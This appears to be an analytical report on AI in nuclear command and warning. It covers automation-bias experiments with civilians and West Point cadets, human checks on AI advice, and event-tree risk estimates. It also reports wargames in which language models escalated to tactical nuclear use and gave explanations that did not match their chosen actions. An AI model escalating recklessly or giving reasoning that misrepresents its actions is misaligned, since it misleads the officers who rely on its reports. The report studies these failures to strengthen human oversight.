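### Were the old machines any better?

The best reply to claims that learned models are a different kind of machine is that these claims overstate how simple and testable the older machines were. NORAD's warning system had 10 million software instructions, more than any one person could understand. It was also statistical, because it compared new infrared signals with those from earlier Soviet launches. Testing it would have taken an impractical 82 years.

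Given this reply, some supposed differences between the two kinds of program do not hold. Once its training is over and its weights are fixed, Detector B is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have preferred deterministic systems. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, but operators can often change that setting. Reliance on statistics is not new either, since any threshold is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms. The limits of testing apply to both kinds of program, and shared errors depend mainly on how engineers connect the parts.

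The objection about opacity still partly holds. A program of 10 million instructions is hard to understand as a whole, but its programmers gave each part a purpose, so an investigator can stop it halfway, compare a value with what it should be, and learn whether the fault came earlier or later. In an ideal case, 24 such checks could find one bad instruction among 10 million, because 2²⁴ is about 17 million. Real programs are messier, but the investigators of the June 1980 failure knew which part to replace and where to add a check, even though they never learned why the chip had failed.

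An investigator can also stop Detector B halfway and read every number inside it. But nobody specified what those numbers should be, so there is nothing to compare them with. This makes it harder to find a fault, repair it without causing another, predict what the model will do with a new kind of missile, and guard against deception. The difference is a matter of degree for a network with three weights and very large for one with billions. It may shrink, since SIPRI thinks further research could make models easier to interpret.

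Generality also remains a difference despite the reply, but only for LLMs and similar models. A learned plume detector has as narrow a job as the radar computers at Thule had. An LLM can do many different tasks, so approving it for one does much less to limit what people will use it for.

These differences already influence what armed forces are willing to use. Horowitz writes that the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. SIPRI cites Russian defence ministry researchers who see the lack of transparency and control as a major constraint on AI in the country's Strategic Rocket Forces. Some experts therefore expect nuclear-armed states to keep using written rules in their nuclear systems. That would be sensible where a rule works well, but learned models could still influence the intelligence that reaches those systems.

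## Does a human check work as well on AI advice as on a computer alarm?

If learned models reach nuclear forces through intelligence reports and staff work, the main protection against their mistakes will be the people who read their output. Officers rejected the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, but each of those alarms indicated only that missiles were on their way, which officers could check against another sensor within minutes. Officers also knew from practice how their machines tended to fail, and in 1983 Petrov already distrusted his new satellite system.

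AI advice can take forms that are harder to check.

| Output | What would prove it wrong | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: 200 missiles are in flight | Other sensors see none | A radar site, by telephone |
| Assessment: an attack is likely within two days | Probably nothing in the time available | Reports that the model has not processed |
| Ranking of military options | No single fact, because it depends on aims | A staff that ranks them separately |
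| Written argument | A false fact or a bad step, if someone finds it | The documents it relies on |

Suppose a model estimates a 70 per cent chance of attack because submarines have left port and a minister has cancelled a trip. An officer can check whether those two things happened, but can't check the 70 per cent figure. Even a week without an attack would not refute the estimate, since it allowed a 30 per cent chance of that outcome.

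A ranking also depends on how much weight it gives to casualties, escalation and the loss of an ally. Critics of the early war plans could read the damage formula and object to it, but nobody writes down a comparable formula for how a language model weighs these outcomes.

People can check the facts and steps in a written argument, but errors in AI advice can be harder to spot than the false missile counts of June 1980. Those counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, whereas AI errors are now often plausible, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). An officer also has less chance to learn a model's faults if they vary by subject and change with the next version.

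### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's output when they would do better to accept it.

Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air-defence missiles, which killed three people. The system's automatic tracking and identification had failed, and its crews habitually left it on automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected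 the identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to measure how people respond to advice. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

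The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

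The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall. In the published equation, 16 per cent appears to correspond to an AI background score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the equation gives roughly 19 per cent. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, while a harder picture raised it by about three and a half. The difficulty of the task therefore affected switching more than what people had heard about the AI's reliability.

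### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
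| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. Their adjusted rate is uncertain, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) does not overlap with the civilians' (15.0 to 21.3 per cent). Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), which gives some support to the view that an officer would treat a model much like another member of staff.

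Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but accept that they can't prove it. In their own analysis, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, which casts some doubt on that explanation. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions used an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The paper counts 516, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Similarly, 8.3 per cent probably understates how often wrong advice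 led a cadet to abandon a right answer, since some of the cadets had started with a wrong one.

### How far is this from a nuclear crisis?

The cadets were about 22 years old and were looking at drawings of aircraft. In the easier rounds, they had a guide with everything they needed to check the answer. No guide can show a warning officer what a nuclear attack looks like when it is mixed with cyber attacks and conflicting reports. The cadets had nothing at stake beyond a few bonus points for taking part. They also worked alone, whereas officers in a warning centre can question one another.

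Some features of the experiment probably made checking easier than it would be in actual use. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so they had a view to defend, whereas an officer who opens a finished assessment may not have formed one. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

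*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein 2026) describes the same problem in aviation, medicine and nuclear work. Experts who use very accurate systems check less for themselves, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the system fails. A more accurate model can therefore result in more undetected errors. Suppose a model errs in 1 report out of 100 and its wary readers catch 90 per cent of the errors. One report in 1,000 then contains an undetected error. If a new model errs in only 1 report out of 500, but its trusting readers catch 40 per cent of the errors, the rate rises to about one in 830.

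Neither experiment tested errors of omission, because participants always had to identify an aircraft before any advice appeared. Omission could be the more serious danger with software that filters out false missile tracks, because the software might remove a real one.

### Language models in simulated crises

The aircraft task also used one-word advice, while a language model can recommend an act of war and explain why. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several early models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

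*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used newer models and longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. An accident could replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action had changed was told it was an accident.

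In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. Strategic nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent means once. Gemini chose strategic war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident intensified a lesser action. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

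These figures do not predict what would happen in a real crisis. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding could therefore bring a side closer to defeat, while deaths did not affect the score. Some prompts also told the models that an opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile called for bravado and a high tolerance for risk.

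Payne replies that if the Cold War setting had determined the results, the three models would have behaved alike, and they did not. Their differences don't show how much of the violence common to all three came from the game's rules. Having people play the same game might have helped to separate the effect of the rules from that of the models, but the tournament had only AI players. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, that the scenarios are artificial, and that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions.

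The differences between conditions are more relevant to human checks than the 95 per cent figure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, an officer who knew GPT-5.2 from unhurried exercises would have wrongly expected it to be cautious when time was short.

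The models' explanations were not a reliable guide to their actions either. In one turn, Claude wrote in its self-assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then chose to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. A reader could easily take such an admission as a sign of careful judgement.

### A human decision on a false picture

A model's output can influence a President who never consults it. Shanahan argues that a leader can keep full control of the decision and still have false confidence in the information behind it. That information comes from intelligence services, conventional forces and many networks that nobody counts as part of nuclear command. If analysts there use AI, their conclusions may reach the President with no sign that AI helped produce them. He warns that in a crisis there may be no time to ask. An adversary could make this worse with faked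 recordings of leaders or false reports written for particular readers.

An example shows how such confidence could arise. Suppose the President puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 100, and three agencies then report preparations for one. Each report is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 56 per cent. If all three agencies used the same model to interpret the same pictures, their reports amount to only one piece of evidence, and the chance is about 5 per cent. The President would be right to trust agreement between three independent agencies, but would have no way of knowing that these three were not independent.

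Human analysts also copy one another's mistakes, but a shared model could spread a mistake faster and to more offices. Shanahan is warning about where AI is heading, not reporting something that has happened. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

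Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, object to treating human approval as a safety standard. An officer who approves every recommendation after a glance still satisfies the definition of a human in the loop. They would instead limit the risk of a bad outcome, as American regulators do for nuclear power. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

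Engineers would estimate that risk with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Let f be the number of times a year that a model invents a threat. Let p₁ be the chance that other systems fail to correct it, p₂ the chance that operators then fail to check the original data, and p₃ the chance that leaders then launch. The yearly risk from this fault is approximately

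f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

With one invented threat a year, and chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the annual risk is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the proposed limit. If the operators check the threat against a summary by the same model, p₂ might rise to one half, which would raise the risk to 1 in 2,000 even though both systems have a human in the loop.

The event tree is more convincing as a way to find weak safeguards than as proof that a system meets the limit. Showing from experience alone that accidental launches happen less than once in 10 million years would take about 30 million years without one. Engineers would instead have to calculate the rate from the probabilities in the tree, and nobody knows p₂ for a frightened crew at night. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human behaviour and organisations badly, and that states may find the risk impossible to estimate with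 confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

### Could AI give people more time to check?

The opposing case is that AI could improve human checks. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI could process large amounts of live data much faster, which might give leaders more time to respond. Shanahan also thinks better early warning could be stabilising in some circumstances.

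AI could save only a limited amount of time. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, ground radars detect the missiles only after ten minutes, because the missiles must first come within their view, and software cannot speed that up. AI might shorten the staff work between the first assessment at minute 4 and the start of the President's deliberation at about minute 10. If it halved those six minutes, the President would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. That would be a real gain unless the military used the time for something else.

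AI might also help people reject a false alarm. In June 1980 SAC's crews stayed on alert for about half an hour after the right officers had recognised the error. An AI program or ordinary software could have compared the screens at every command post and shown at once that they disagreed and that no sensor had detected a missile. An officer could have confirmed both facts by telephone.

The case for AI is therefore stronger when it points officers to evidence they can check than when it gives them a conclusion. Even a tool meant to expose false alarms could wrongly dismiss a real attack. Su and colleagues think that the fear of missing an attack, especially one by stealthy weapons, may push states to adopt AI more widely and quickly.

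### Comparing the remedies

Independent channels have the best record, because separate sensor data helped officers reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. For AI advice, a command would need analysts who read the original reports without seeing the model's conclusion, and perhaps a second model trained on different data. As in the aircraft experiments, officers could also write down their own judgement before they see the model's. These checks take time and staff, so a command that bought a model to save both will be tempted to do without the second team.

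Displaying the model's uncertainty is easier, but the evidence for it is mixed. Cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, while the comparable civilians hardly did. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, but the experiment assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. A displayed probability is useful only if it matches how often events happen, so about 70 out of 100 events given a 70 per cent chance should occur. Developers could test this for rocket detection but not for nuclear attacks. Longer explanations are not a safe substitute. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs which make people verify the output work better.

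Training with deliberate errors would counter the complacency that comes from using an accurate model. Instructors could plant wrong assessments in exercises and tell officers afterwards which ones they had missed. The results would also give a rough value for p₂. If officers missed 10 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 5 and 18 per cent. The exercises would need to run on a separate computer, since simulated data caused the false alarm of November 1979. The West Point results are encouraging for training in general, but the experiment did not test this method. Officers in an exercise also know that no missiles are coming, so they may respond differently in a real alert.

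Excluding AI from some functions is the only one of these remedies that does not rely on somebody noticing a mistake. Shanahan thinks careful study may justify prohibitions in some cases. Saltini and Pan object that a ban on certain types of AI does not guarantee a low risk of accidental launch, because the remaining systems can also fail. They are right, but a ban can still be useful. Ranking nuclear options during an attack is a good candidate for exclusion, because officers would have only minutes to examine the ranking and no second source that could settle whether it was right.

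Such a ban would be hard to enforce if staff had a general-purpose model on another computer. The disclosure rule Shanahan proposes for analysts who use such models would help. An officer who saw the disclosure could ask whether anyone had read the original reports and, if so, call that person before briefing the President.
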